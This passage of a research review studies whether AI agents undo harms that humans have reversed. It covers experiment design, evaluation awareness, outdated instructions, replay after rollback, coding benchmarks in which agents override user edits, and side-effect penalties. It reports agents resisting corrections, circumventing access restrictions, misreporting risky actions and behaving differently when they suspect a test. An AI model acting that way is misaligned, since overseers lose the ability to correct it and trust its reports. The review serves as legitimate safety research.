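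The responses are ordered by how hard they make it to correct the agent, not by how strongly they suggest a goal. Trying a different route is still better evidence of a goal than repetition, as section 2 explained. Concealment needs separate evidence, because an agent that points the job at a missing folder and openly reports the change has not hidden anything.

Even the last response can be accidental. For example, a maintenance script might lock the settings file while it runs, which would prevent the engineer from restarting the backups. Experimenters should check how often each response occurs in the never-happened arm before concluding that it was aimed at the engineer. They also need a way to end the run that the agent cannot reach. If the agent removes the engineer's access, the harm moves from the restorable class to the hard-to-recover class, and the test can't continue as designed.

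The number of runs shrinks with each round. In the second invented case, only the 40 runs in which the agent restored the harm would receive a second reversal. If 20 of those agents restored it again, the rate would be 50% of the 40 runs (with a standard error of about 8 points) and 20% of the original 100. Reports should give both figures, because the 40 runs are not a random sample and include only agents that have already shown a tendency to restore the harm.

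### What the agent notices and how long it has left

For each run, experimenters should record the first input after the reversal that showed the agent the backups were on. Discarding runs in which no such input appeared could leave too many agents that need the backups off, because those agents may check the schedule more often.

Test designers can instead make sure that every agent sees the schedule's status, for example by printing it in the output of the command that opens the next batch. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* similarly puts the codes a model needs for the harmful action only in the messages that contain the relevant facts, so the model cannot take the action without opening them. The never-happened arm should print the same status line, in case the line itself gives the agent the idea of stopping the backups.

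All arms also need the same amount of work and budget after the fork. Suppose a script has a 20% chance of stopping the backups in each batch. The harm then arises in 20% of runs with one batch left, and in about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five left. An experimenter who compared a late reversal with an early never-happened arm could mistake this difference for a change in the agent's behaviour. The arm in which the causing step is over starts later in the task, so it needs its own never-happened arm starting from the same stage.

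An agent may leave a repair alone only because it has too few tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) left for another action. Huang and colleagues gave every continuation the same limit of one million tokens. A restoration test should also record how many tokens remained when the agent stopped, so that readers can see whether it had enough to do more.

### Agents that recognise a test

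An agent may leave the backups on because it suspects it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. The research review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that recognition had a limited effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated.

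*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make models behave more safely even if they never mention it. Searching the agent's transcript for remarks about tests would therefore not be enough to rule out this effect.

Subtracting the never-happened rate doesn't remove the problem either. A backup schedule that restarts without explanation is odder than one that has been running all along, so the silent-reversal arm probably looks more like a test. If suspicion makes the agent more careful, it will restore the harm less often in that arm, and the score will be too low. An agent that would stop the backups again after an engineer restarted them in ordinary use could score close to zero.

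*Instrumental Choices* tries to limit such suspicion with ordinary, low-stakes tasks and prompts that do not hint at the shortcut. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures the effect directly by comparing a model's behaviour in matched settings that resemble a test to different degrees. For the migration, experimenters could run the silent reversal on two servers, one with an ordinary maintenance history and one that is bare and has an obviously artificial name. If the agent restored the stoppage in 40 of 100 runs on the first server and 15 of 100 on the second, the lower rate would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. Similar rates would be more reassuring, although the agent might have recognised both servers as tests.

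## What can make an agent bring back a harm it does not want?

An agent can stop the backups again even when stopping them is of no use to it. It may be running a routine, misreading the repair, following an outdated note, repeating an action it has no record of, or obeying one instruction over another. Each of these causes leaves traces that an engineer or experimenter can look for. A penalty on side effects can also make an agent restore a harm, as a later section explains.

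### The rest of the task produces the harm again

If the agent's plan still contains the step that stopped the backups, the harm returns the next time that step runs, as it does with the maintenance script.

Faults of this kind seem to be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to where each error began. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for stopping, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated the fault. These counts are rough because a language model did the tracing and no human checked how reliable it was.

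A step that would otherwise run only once can also bring a harm back if the task still depends on its effect. Suppose copying requires the old server to be in a maintenance mode that also halts the backups, and the engineer switches the mode off. The agent has to switch it back on to continue copying, which halts the backups again.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how often agents redo a change that has gone missing. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database in a simulation of everyday apps, then had two models continue from that point. In some continuations they kept the change, and in others they undid it but left the agent's history showing that it had succeeded. The models repeated the request in 53% of continuations when the change was missing and in 10% when it was still there.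 This is the nearest available measurement of how agents respond when a change is reversed without their being told. But users' tasks required these changes, so redoing them was usually right, and the result doesn't show how often agents would redo a harm.

The engineer can recognize a routine by its timing, because the script issues its stop command at the same point in every batch, whether or not anyone has restarted the backups. To test whether the agent only needs maintenance mode, the engineer can exempt the backup job from it. If the agent then turns the mode on and leaves the backups running, it did not need them to stop.

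### The agent takes the repair for a fault

Suppose the restarted backup job locks a table, which makes a copy fail. The agent receives an error message that doesn't mention the engineer. It looks for the cause, finds the backups running when its notes list them as off, and stops them so the copy can go through. It has reversed the engineer's decision while believing it was fixing the server.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts errors by the response they call for. If an error is temporary, the agent can try again. If it identifies a wrong value, the agent should correct the value. If the system denies permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. Ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. When humans reverse a harmful outcome without telling the agent, the reversal is probably closest to an ambiguous error. An agent that treats it as a wrong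 setting to correct will restore the harm.

Agents often respond to ordinary faults by taking risky actions. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave four agent systems simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated faults such as missing files, denied permissions and unavailable web pages. No one was attacking the agents or trying to mislead them. In 1,244 of 1,920 runs with a fault, just under 65%, the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated as medium or high risk. Agents searched well beyond the task, got around access restrictions, contacted outsiders or misreported what they had done. They disclosed only about half of these actions in their final reports. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the rate of risky actions.

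The researchers also ran the same tasks without faults. Runs with a fault took two to three times as many steps, and those with unsafe behaviour were longer on average than those without. This fits the idea that agents behave unsafely while looking for a way past the fault, although a correlation with length can't prove it. The faults were also not human decisions. An agent might behave better if it recognised that an engineer was behind the restart, but it would have no reason to if it mistook the restart for a fault.

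Experimenters can test for this cause by keeping the restart the same and varying what the agent can learn about its origin. In half the runs, the server's log would attribute the restart to the engineer's account, and in the other half to an automatic reboot. If the agent stops the backups only after the apparent reboot, it was probably treating the restart as a fault. Stopping the backups may still have served the agent's goal, since an agent short of disk space could also defer to a person but override a reboot. Adding a disk would help distinguish these cases.

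### The agent acts on an outdated record

Agents work from their own notes, summaries of their earlier work, and instruction files that users write. When the engineer restarts the backups, none of these are updated. If a project file still contains the line "keep scheduled jobs suspended during the migration", the agent may stop the backups again just by following the file.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how coding agents handle outdated instruction files. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code used one convention and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might record messages with a logging tool while the file specified print statements. They then had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI add a feature to each project.

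Without further guidance, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. A preference for particular conventions can't explain this, because each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others.

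When code in a real project differs from an old instruction file, it is usually because people changed the code, so an agent that rewrites the code to match the file undoes their change. In this experiment, though, nobody had reversed the agents' own work. Xu and Wu raised the share of choices that matched the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4% with one sentence in the user's own instruction file. It told the agents to follow the code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each disagreement.

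Long tasks add another source of outdated records. When an agent's history approaches the limit of what the model can read, software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

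Estimates of how often summaries lose such instructions vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' broader tests, summaries kept only 17% of the constraints on average, whereas *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports about 81% in real coding sessions. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long, often unrelated conversations, while users in the coding sessions gave instructions about their current work. Even in those sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build. "Leave the backups on" is an instruction of the first kind, so an agent could obey it at first and then stop the backups after a compaction.

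A summary can also preserve a claim that was never true. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. After compaction, an agent can't tell which entries came from the server and which the summarising software inferred. If the software wrote "backups must stay off" because of one slow copy, the agent might treat this as an established requirement.

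In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) find the record responsible by removing or changing one record, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the agent proposes a different action. For the migration, experimenters could delete the line about suspended jobs and restart the agent from the same state several times. If it now usually leaves the backups on, the line was causing it to turn them off. They would still have to check whether the line was wrong, because an agent that needs space may be acting on an accurate note that the disk is full.

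### The agent loses the record of its action

The engineer might undo the change by restoring both the server and the agent to an earlier state. Many software frameworks for building agents save checkpoints for this purpose. The restored agent has no record that it stopped the backups or that anyone objected. It has the same history that led it to stop them the first time, so it may well stop them again.

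When a rewound agent repeats an action, the system receiving the request may treat it as new. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with payments. Rewinding an agent doesn't undo a payment that a bank has already made. Ordinary programs avoid paying twice by attaching a unique reference to each request. If a program crashes and resends the same request, the bank's system recognises the reference and ignores the repeat. A rewound language model writes the request from scratch and may generate a new reference, in which case the bank's system processes a second payment.

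In a small test with simulated services, all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint produced a duplicate, compared with none of the ten runs that did not. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover actions for all 12 frameworks they surveyed. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent and having a second model compare each new request with it. If a request is equivalent to one in the log, the agent would receive the earlier result instead of running the action again. They have not yet built this system.

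Sometimes the framework repeats the action without any decision by the model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks using fixed programs in place of a language model and found that no two followed the same rules for resuming. CrewAI reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeats after a pause for human input but not after a crash. If the stop command were among the repeated steps, the model's motives would not explain why it ran again.

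Keeping the agent's whole memory isn't a complete solution either. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that an agent may repeat its failure if it retains too little, and may carry outdated claims into the restored state if it retains too much. For example, it may remember that "backups are off" after the server has returned to an earlier state in which they were on. Their method keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt and leaves out claims about the current state.

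Replay complicates the earlier argument that varied actions are better evidence of a goal than repeated ones. When an agent regenerates a stop command, it may identify the job by name instead of by number, or add a different option. It is still suspending the same job, so an observer shouldn't count this as a new route. Even a real change of route isn't conclusive evidence of a goal. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a new plan typically changed the agent's next action but kept the same mistaken belief, and the problem came back in another form.

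The agent's context shows whether replay is a possible explanation. If it contains neither the first stoppage nor the repair, the second stoppage shows only how often the agent would stop the backups from that point, which is what the never-happened arm measures. Experimenters can add a short, accurate account of both events and run the agent again. If the agent no longer stops the backups, the missing record probably caused the second stoppage.

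Pakhomov and colleagues found that such a record can strongly affect whether a model repeats an action. When the history of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrongly showed that adding a row to a database had failed, the model added the row again in 51.25% of continuations, compared with 3.75% when the history correctly showed success. The false error message also stated that no data had changed, which may account for part of the difference.

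### The agent ranks the original task above the correction

An agent may stop the backups again even when it knows about the repair and the reason for it. Suppose the company originally asked the agent to finish copying by Friday, whatever else had to wait, and the backups slow the copying down. The engineer's later instruction to leave the backups on conflicts with that request. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes conflicts between a lasting instruction and a later one as common in long conversations. Ambiguous shutdown instructions raise a similar problem.

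Which instruction a model follows depends partly on how the instruction reaches it. Developers train models to rank instructions from users and operators above text from tools, because a file or web page might contain planted commands. Xu and Wu attribute their agents' behaviour to this training, since the instruction file arrived as an instruction and the code as tool output. If the engineer writes "needed every night, do not suspend" as a comment in the schedule file, the same training may lead the agent to treat it as low-priority information, however clear the wording.

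Putting the correction in the system message, where operators put their standing rules, doesn't reliably solve this. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions and varied how the instructions reached the model. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model they tested followed the later lines in most cases. Another model, gpt-oss, followed the policy in most of the cases in which it acted.

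Experimenters can test for this cause by delivering the same correction, word for word, in different ways. If the agent stops the backups in most runs when the correction is a comment in a file, but in few when it is a message from the user, ranking explains much of the difference. *ConInstruct* (2025) distinguishes models that ignore a conflict, ask the user to settle it, or settle it themselves and mention that they did. The agent's own report is weaker evidence, because an agent that mentions the deadline may be giving its real reason, but an agent that wanted the backups off could give the same one.

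### Which mistakes better information can cure

The company loses the same backup whether the agent stopped the backups again by mistake or on purpose. A script that runs with every batch might even stop them more reliably than an agent that wants them stopped. All these causes therefore matter for safety, but several have a cheaper remedy than retraining the agent or taking it out of service.

The clearest evidence comes from *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on routine operational work in a simulation that always offered a permitted way to finish. When a summary of the agent's history omitted the limits on what it was allowed to do, the agent broke them in 87% of runs. When the summary kept the limits, the agent broke them in none of the runs, although the task was the same and the forbidden action was still available. However, the study used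 explicit limits, and limits in real work are often not explicit.

Giving the agent information doesn't always work so well. In the inbox experiment, repeating the user's instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. A correction also has to be made in the record the agent will use next time. Peng and colleagues note that blocking an action leaves the outdated record in place to guide later actions. In their benchmark of 150 coding tasks with faulty records, an agent acted correctly in 38.7% of cases, and in 93.3% when their system found and repaired the records first.

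The information an agent needs depends on why it brings the harm back. An agent that mistook the restart for a fault needs to know that a person did it, and an agent following an old note needs the note corrected. A rewound agent needs to be told what it did before. If a scripted routine brings the harm back, someone has to change the script, or the agent has to know enough to change it.

When instructions conflict, by contrast, the agent already has the facts but needs to know which instruction takes precedence. Xu and Wu added a sentence that gave their agents this information. If a person with authority over the task says plainly that the backups come before the deadline, and the agent acknowledges this but stops the backups anyway, its action is much less likely to be a mistake. The agent has then failed to accept correction, whether or not it wants the backups off.

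### Why an agent may leave a reversal alone

An agent can also look more compliant than it is because it does not know that a change is missing. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, the task had called for the change, but the models did not repeat the request in 47% of continuations in which the change was missing. Some may have achieved the same result with a different request. But the models completed only 28% of tasks in this condition, compared with 45% when the history correctly showed that the change had not taken effect, so in many continuations they probably never found out that it was missing.

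Other studies describe the same weakness. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their surroundings before and after a change. *STT-Arena* (2026) lists acting on an outdated view of the world among the main ways that agents fail. They often do this by calling the same tools again without checking what has changed. Seeing evidence of a change may not be enough to prevent the error. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often encountered signs of a change but didn't work out its cause. In the study of 95 failed runs, 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure, and agents acted on it in only seven of those.

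An agent may also notice the repair but be unable to reverse it. The engineer might have restarted the backups from an account that the agent can't override, or the command that worked on the first day might now require a password. Experimenters can check this by asking the agent to stop the backups on a separate copy of the server. If it can't, they can't infer what it wanted from its leaving the backups running during the test.

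## What do coding agents do when a person changes their work in mid-task?

A limited search of recent preprints, which may have missed one, found no experiment that reverses a harmful side effect while an agent is working and scores whether the agent restores it. The two closest papers study related questions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 failures between people and agents, and puts 42 of them (6%) in a category called "no effective repair". The category includes corrections that don't hold, which is how restoration would look to a user. It also includes harms that nobody could undo, such as when an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* has agents clean up a harm and people judge which of two agents did it better. The agent makes the repair, so there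 is no human repair for it to undo.

The closest evidence comes from coding agents. Programmers often change files that an agent is still working on, and version control makes those changes easy to trace.

### How often people push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7%. They did one or the other in about half of all turns.

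Pushback includes corrections, which redirect the agent or supply missing information, and reports that something is broken. It also includes rejections, in which the user explicitly undoes or refuses the agent's work. Only rejections resemble a reversal, so 45.7% is not the rate at which people reverse agents' work. The figure also counts only what users wrote, so it misses changes they made without saying so. Such changes may be common. Tan, Meng and colleagues (*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, 2026) analysed the released sessions and found changes to the project attributed to the user in 59.0% of them.

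Users also left about 30% of the code that agents had written out of their commits. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. This does not show that agents rarely restored deleted code, because a commit records only what the developer finally accepted, and an agent could have put the code back several times before then.

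These rates describe what users do, while the study's evidence on what agents do next comes from individual sessions. In one, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections, which Baumann and colleagues attribute to its not checking its assumptions. In another, the user interrupted an agent that was running installation commands instead of editing a text file, then repeated the original request word for word. Agents stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which suggests that few would ask the engineer before touching the backups again.

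If a user gave up on an agent's work entirely, the session was never committed and does not appear in the sample, so some of the worst failures to accept a correction may be missing. The developers were also early adopters who chose to publish their logs, and language models assigned the pushback labels.

Recorded sessions could still supply realistic reversals for a restoration test. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 real sessions with new agents and a simulated user whose replies adapted to what each agent did. One agent was instructed to repeat the actions that the original user had corrected, objected to or reverted, and another to avoid them. The agent that avoided them had a win rate of 66.3%, judged by how much of the work it completed and how many messages the user had to send. Because the first agent was told to repeat the actions, the result does not show how often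 agents repeat a reverted action unprompted. Experimenters could measure this by dropping the instruction, having the simulated user revert the action whenever it occurred, and counting how often the agent repeated it.

### Mistaken edits that the agent should remove

Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch, a framework that inserts a mistaken edit into the code while an agent is fixing a bug. The main experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in open-source Python projects. Each task has tests that fail until someone fixes the issue. Tan and colleagues used three models' earlier attempts to find the lines that mattered. A separate agent then wrote a small edit near those lines, of the kind a confident but mistaken developer might make. These edits changed seven lines on average.

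They checked each edit against the tests. Let V equal 1 if the tests for the issue pass and 0 if they don't. A fully validated edit meets three conditions:

- V(edit alone) = 0, so the edit does not solve the task.
- V(reference repair alone) = 1, so the task has a known solution.
- V(edit and reference repair together) = 0, so the known solution fails while the edit is in place.

Of the 192 edits used, 150 met all three criteria. For the other 42, the reference repair no longer fit the edited file, which made the combined check impossible. Another eight tasks had no suitable edit, so the agents received only a message.

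The software applies the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant lines, up to three times in a run. Each time, a simulated user sends a message defending the edit. The user starts out friendly but becomes firmer, and by the third message insists that the agent stop reverting or rewriting the edit. If the agent has removed the edit, the software puts it back where it can. The second and third times most resemble the repeated reversals in a restoration test.

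Nine models attempted the tasks with and without the edits, three times each:

| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
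| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. Interruption alone does not explain it. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a small helpful edit, those models' average fell by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points after mistaken edits.

Four of the models also ran with the edit but no message, which resembles the silent-reversal arm of a restoration test. They lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. A message announcing the edit did not reliably help. GLM 5.1 lost 1.5 points with the message instead of 4.0 without it, but the other three did slightly worse with it. Each comparison used one run per task, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

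Tan and colleagues examined all 526 runs in which a model failed with the edits on a task it had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting behaviour from the user's edit was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced the edit with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the problem. Two separate calls to GPT 5.5 labelled each run without seeing which model had produced it, and they agreed on the main cause in 93.9% of cases.

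Some of the 63.3% is surely deference, but individual runs show that an agent can leave a person's change in place without accepting it, so counting surviving edits alone can overstate compliance. In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for text planted in its command output and ignored them. It wrote the correct fix but never removed the user's code, which by then appeared three times in the file. In another task, GLM 5.1 wrote a correct one-line fix but left the user's check above it, which stopped the fix from running on most databases.

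Tan and colleagues examined how agents responded after the last edit in a smaller sample of 90 runs, ten from each model, with equal numbers of successes and failures where they could. In 64 runs (71.1%), the agent counteracted the edit by removing it, replacing it or working against it. In another 25 (27.8%), the agent kept the edit or built on it, and in one it made no clear commitment. Agents still failed in 18 of the 64 runs where they counteracted the edit.

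The 71.1% figure comes from a mix of successful and failed runs and the 63.3% figure only from failed ones, so they don't conflict. The 71.1% doesn't estimate the rate for all runs, because only 47 of the 90 runs in its sample succeeded, compared with about two-thirds of all runs with edits. The sample's make-up implies that agents counteracted the edit in 46 of the 47 successful runs and 18 of the 43 failed ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of successes and failures among all runs with edits gives roughly 79%. These agents therefore usually overrode a person who had made the same change three times and asked them to leave it alone.

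Claude Opus 4.8 often made further edits impossible. It typically reverted the user's change and rewrote the surrounding lines, so the software could no longer find where to insert the edit. This was probably a by-product of rewriting the code, though in section 3's list of responses it would look like blocking the next reversal.

### Legitimate changes that the agent should keep

In SWE-Shift, by contrast, the mid-task change is legitimate. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of matched continuations, one "clean" and one "shifted" by a change relevant to the task. Their 120 scenarios fall into 12 families, including code added by a user, corrective feedback, a revised goal and outdated evidence. Each scenario forks at nine points, which gives 1,080 planned comparisons for each of 17 coding systems.

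All 17 agents did worse when a person changed their work mid-task. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.35% of runs without a change and 24.79% of runs with one. Part of this drop is due to stricter scoring, because runs with a change have to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent looked at the new state before its first edit. An agent can therefore write working code, keep the person's change and still fail.

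Chance is a less likely explanation. Huang and colleagues did not control the models' randomness, so some clean successes would have failed on a second attempt even with nothing changed. But if two attempts from the same state are independent, an agent that succeeds 67% of the time should repeat 67% of its successes on average, or more if some states are easier than others. Only 30.2% of GPT-6 Astra's clean successes also succeeded in the shifted continuation.

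Systems could often keep a person's work when it was visible in the code. When a user added valid code in the region the agent was editing, Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% for success in both continuations and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8%. All 17 systems scored zero when the change affected their tools or session, and also when their evidence was outdated.

Huang and colleagues describe two cases of corrective feedback in detail, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a reviewer asked the agent to list a software component in a particular position. The agent put the component in the right place, but it also edited a test file outside its permitted scope and so failed the strict score. In the other, a reviewer asked for quieter logging of connections that had closed as expected, while deliveries with no acknowledgement record still had to count as failed. The agent made the logging quieter but broke the existing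 requirement by returning an empty result for those deliveries.

The two cases with a revised goal are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the clean continuation. In one, the original request was to switch off a tool's check for duplicated code when a setting was zero. The new goal also required that the tool not read the files at all. The agent added an early exit at one point, but the tool still computed similarities elsewhere. In the other case, the revision set new rules for collecting documentation, and the agent missed an entry. Both times the agent tried to meet the revised goal but fell short, and neither record describes it going back to the old goal after learning of the new one.

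GPT-5.6 Sol also cooperated in two cases where a cancellation arrived after an action had taken effect outside the workspace. It read the cancellation and called the function that compensates for the action. It failed both cases because of the state of the code, but it did not try to keep the cancelled effect.

The case closest to undoing a person's work comes from another Django task. The agent had to make two database operations, adding an index and removing it, cancel out. After the fork, a collaborator added a shared policy that controls when such operations may be combined. GPT-5.6 Sol first used the policy in its solution, then removed it and compared the names directly. All 39 original tests passed, but a separate check found that the collaborator's addition was missing.

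The agent can't have overlooked the policy, since it had used it. Its actions don't show why it removed the policy, and it may simply have preferred shorter code. The tests could not detect the removal because they covered only the original issue. A restoration test that scored the migration only by whether every table had arrived would also pass an agent that had switched the backups off again.

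Better information helped only slightly. Huang and colleagues told five systems about the change, then showed them the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change. Together these steps raised success in both continuations by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%. Removing the old dialogue produced the largest gain in four of the five systems, which fits the earlier evidence about agents that follow outdated records.

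### Why these overrides are not evidence of pursuing harm

When an agent in SWE-Touch removes the user's edit three times, it persists despite human opposition, and it may change its method as it does so. By Powers's test it is controlling something, but that is the bug fix it was asked to produce. The same persistence would be alarming if the agent were switching off backups, and the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would also persist in pursuing an outcome nobody had requested.

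The agent doesn't first cause a harmful side effect in either benchmark, so there is no harm for a person to reverse. SWE-Shift's clean continuations control for the agent's earlier history, but they don't show whether an agent that removed a collaborator's code needed to remove it, because no arm of the experiment eliminates that need. SWE-chat contains real reversals but doesn't hold other conditions fixed, so an agent that repeats a rejected change may have misunderstood the request or be following an old note.

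### Overriding a mistake and overriding a repair

An agent does well on SWE-Touch if it removes a person's change and continues towards its original outcome, but the same behaviour is a failure in a restoration test. Across the nine models, those that more often revised or removed the edit in their failed runs tended to lose fewer points overall, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer who selected models by their SWE-Touch score might therefore also be selecting models that undo repairs.

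An agent that never altered a human's change would pass every restoration test, but it would fail most of SWE-Touch and leave in place bugs that people had introduced by mistake. Tan and colleagues suggest training agents neither to accept every user edit nor to revert edits automatically.

Both kinds of test could reward an agent that tells the person about the conflict and waits for an answer. SWE-Touch gives no credit for this, because a run counts as solved only if the tests pass. That scoring is debatable, because the simulated user has said plainly that the edit should stay. If that user owns the project, an agent that removes the edit is working against a correction, even though the correction is wrong. The tests represent the original request, so scoring by them in effect ranks that request above what the user says later.

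The changed file alone may not tell an agent whether it is looking at a mistake or a repair. Both appear as a difference between what the agent left and what it now finds. To distinguish them, it would need to know:

- Who made the change. Claude Opus 4.8 treated real messages from the simulated user as an attack, and an agent could as easily treat an attack as a message from the user.
- Whether that person may decide the matter. Each SWE-Shift scenario specifies who can authorise an update and which requirements remain in force. Real projects seldom spell this out.
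- What the change is for. The engineer's restart looks arbitrary to an agent that doesn't know the company needs a copy every night.
- Whether the task can be finished with the change in place. A validated SWE-Touch edit defeats the known solution, whereas the migration agent can always copy the tables in smaller batches.
- What would be lost if the agent judged wrongly, and whether anyone could recover it.

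Whether the task can still be finished is probably the most useful of these, because an agent can often find that out for itself. If it can finish without undoing the person's change, it has little reason to undo it. If it can't, the decision depends on how likely the change is to be a mistake and how much harm each possible error would do. Let p be the chance that the change is a mistake, M the harm from leaving a mistake in place and R the harm from undoing a genuine repair. Overriding the person has the lower expected harm only if pM is greater than (1 − p)R, or equivalently if p is greater than R / (R + M). If the two harms are equal, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure that the person is wrong. If undoing a repair would do 99 times as much harm, as it might when the customer records have no other copy, the agent needs to be more than 99% sure. In most such cases, asking would do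 less harm than either error.

This calculation leaves out who has the authority to decide. A company may want its engineer's decision to stand even when the agent is right, because the company can't check the agent's estimate of p, and an agent that misjudges p will confidently override good repairs.

An experiment could test whether agents distinguish mistaken edits from genuine repairs by mixing the two, matched for size, timing and message wording. Suppose one agent overrides 80% of the mistakes and 75% of the repairs, while another overrides 60% and 5%. A test with only mistaken edits would favour the first agent, even though the second is far better at telling the two apart, with a gap of 55 points compared with 5. SWE-Touch already includes helpful edits, but the comparison it reports is based on how many tasks the agents solved. An agent could have deleted a helpful edit, written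 its own fix and received full marks, so the experimenters would also need to record whether each human change was still there at the end.

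## Can a penalty on side effects make an agent bring a harm back?

An agent's training reward, like its task, records and instructions, can lead it to restore a harm that people have reversed. Developers who want an agent to leave its surroundings alone can reduce its reward for every change it makes. Some versions of this penalty also give the agent a reason to undo changes that people make, including repairs.

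Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline state that s is compared with. The deviation d measures how far s is from b, and the weight β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. An agent that has to cross a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so a modest penalty is enough to protect the vase. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much people wanted it.

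### Three baselines

On the fourth day of the migration, the baseline could be any of these:

- Starting state: the server as it was on the first morning, before the agent did anything.
- Inaction: the server as it would be now if the agent had never acted. It includes whatever colleagues would have changed in the meantime.
- Stepwise inaction: the server as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It includes everything that the agent and other people did before that.

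The baseline can be a bad state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses baselines to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge how well an agent has done. If the old server was going to fail on the third day, the inaction baseline is a failed server, so saving it counts as an impact.

### Three measures of deviation

The measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a predictable world, it equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount no larger than 1. It is zero if there is no route. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, every state the agent can reach has a reachability of 1.

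- Unreachability = 1 − R(s; b).
- Relative reachability = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).
- Attainable utility = the average, over a set of reward functions i, of |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|, where Vᵢ is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect from a given state.

Unreachability measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states have become harder to reach.

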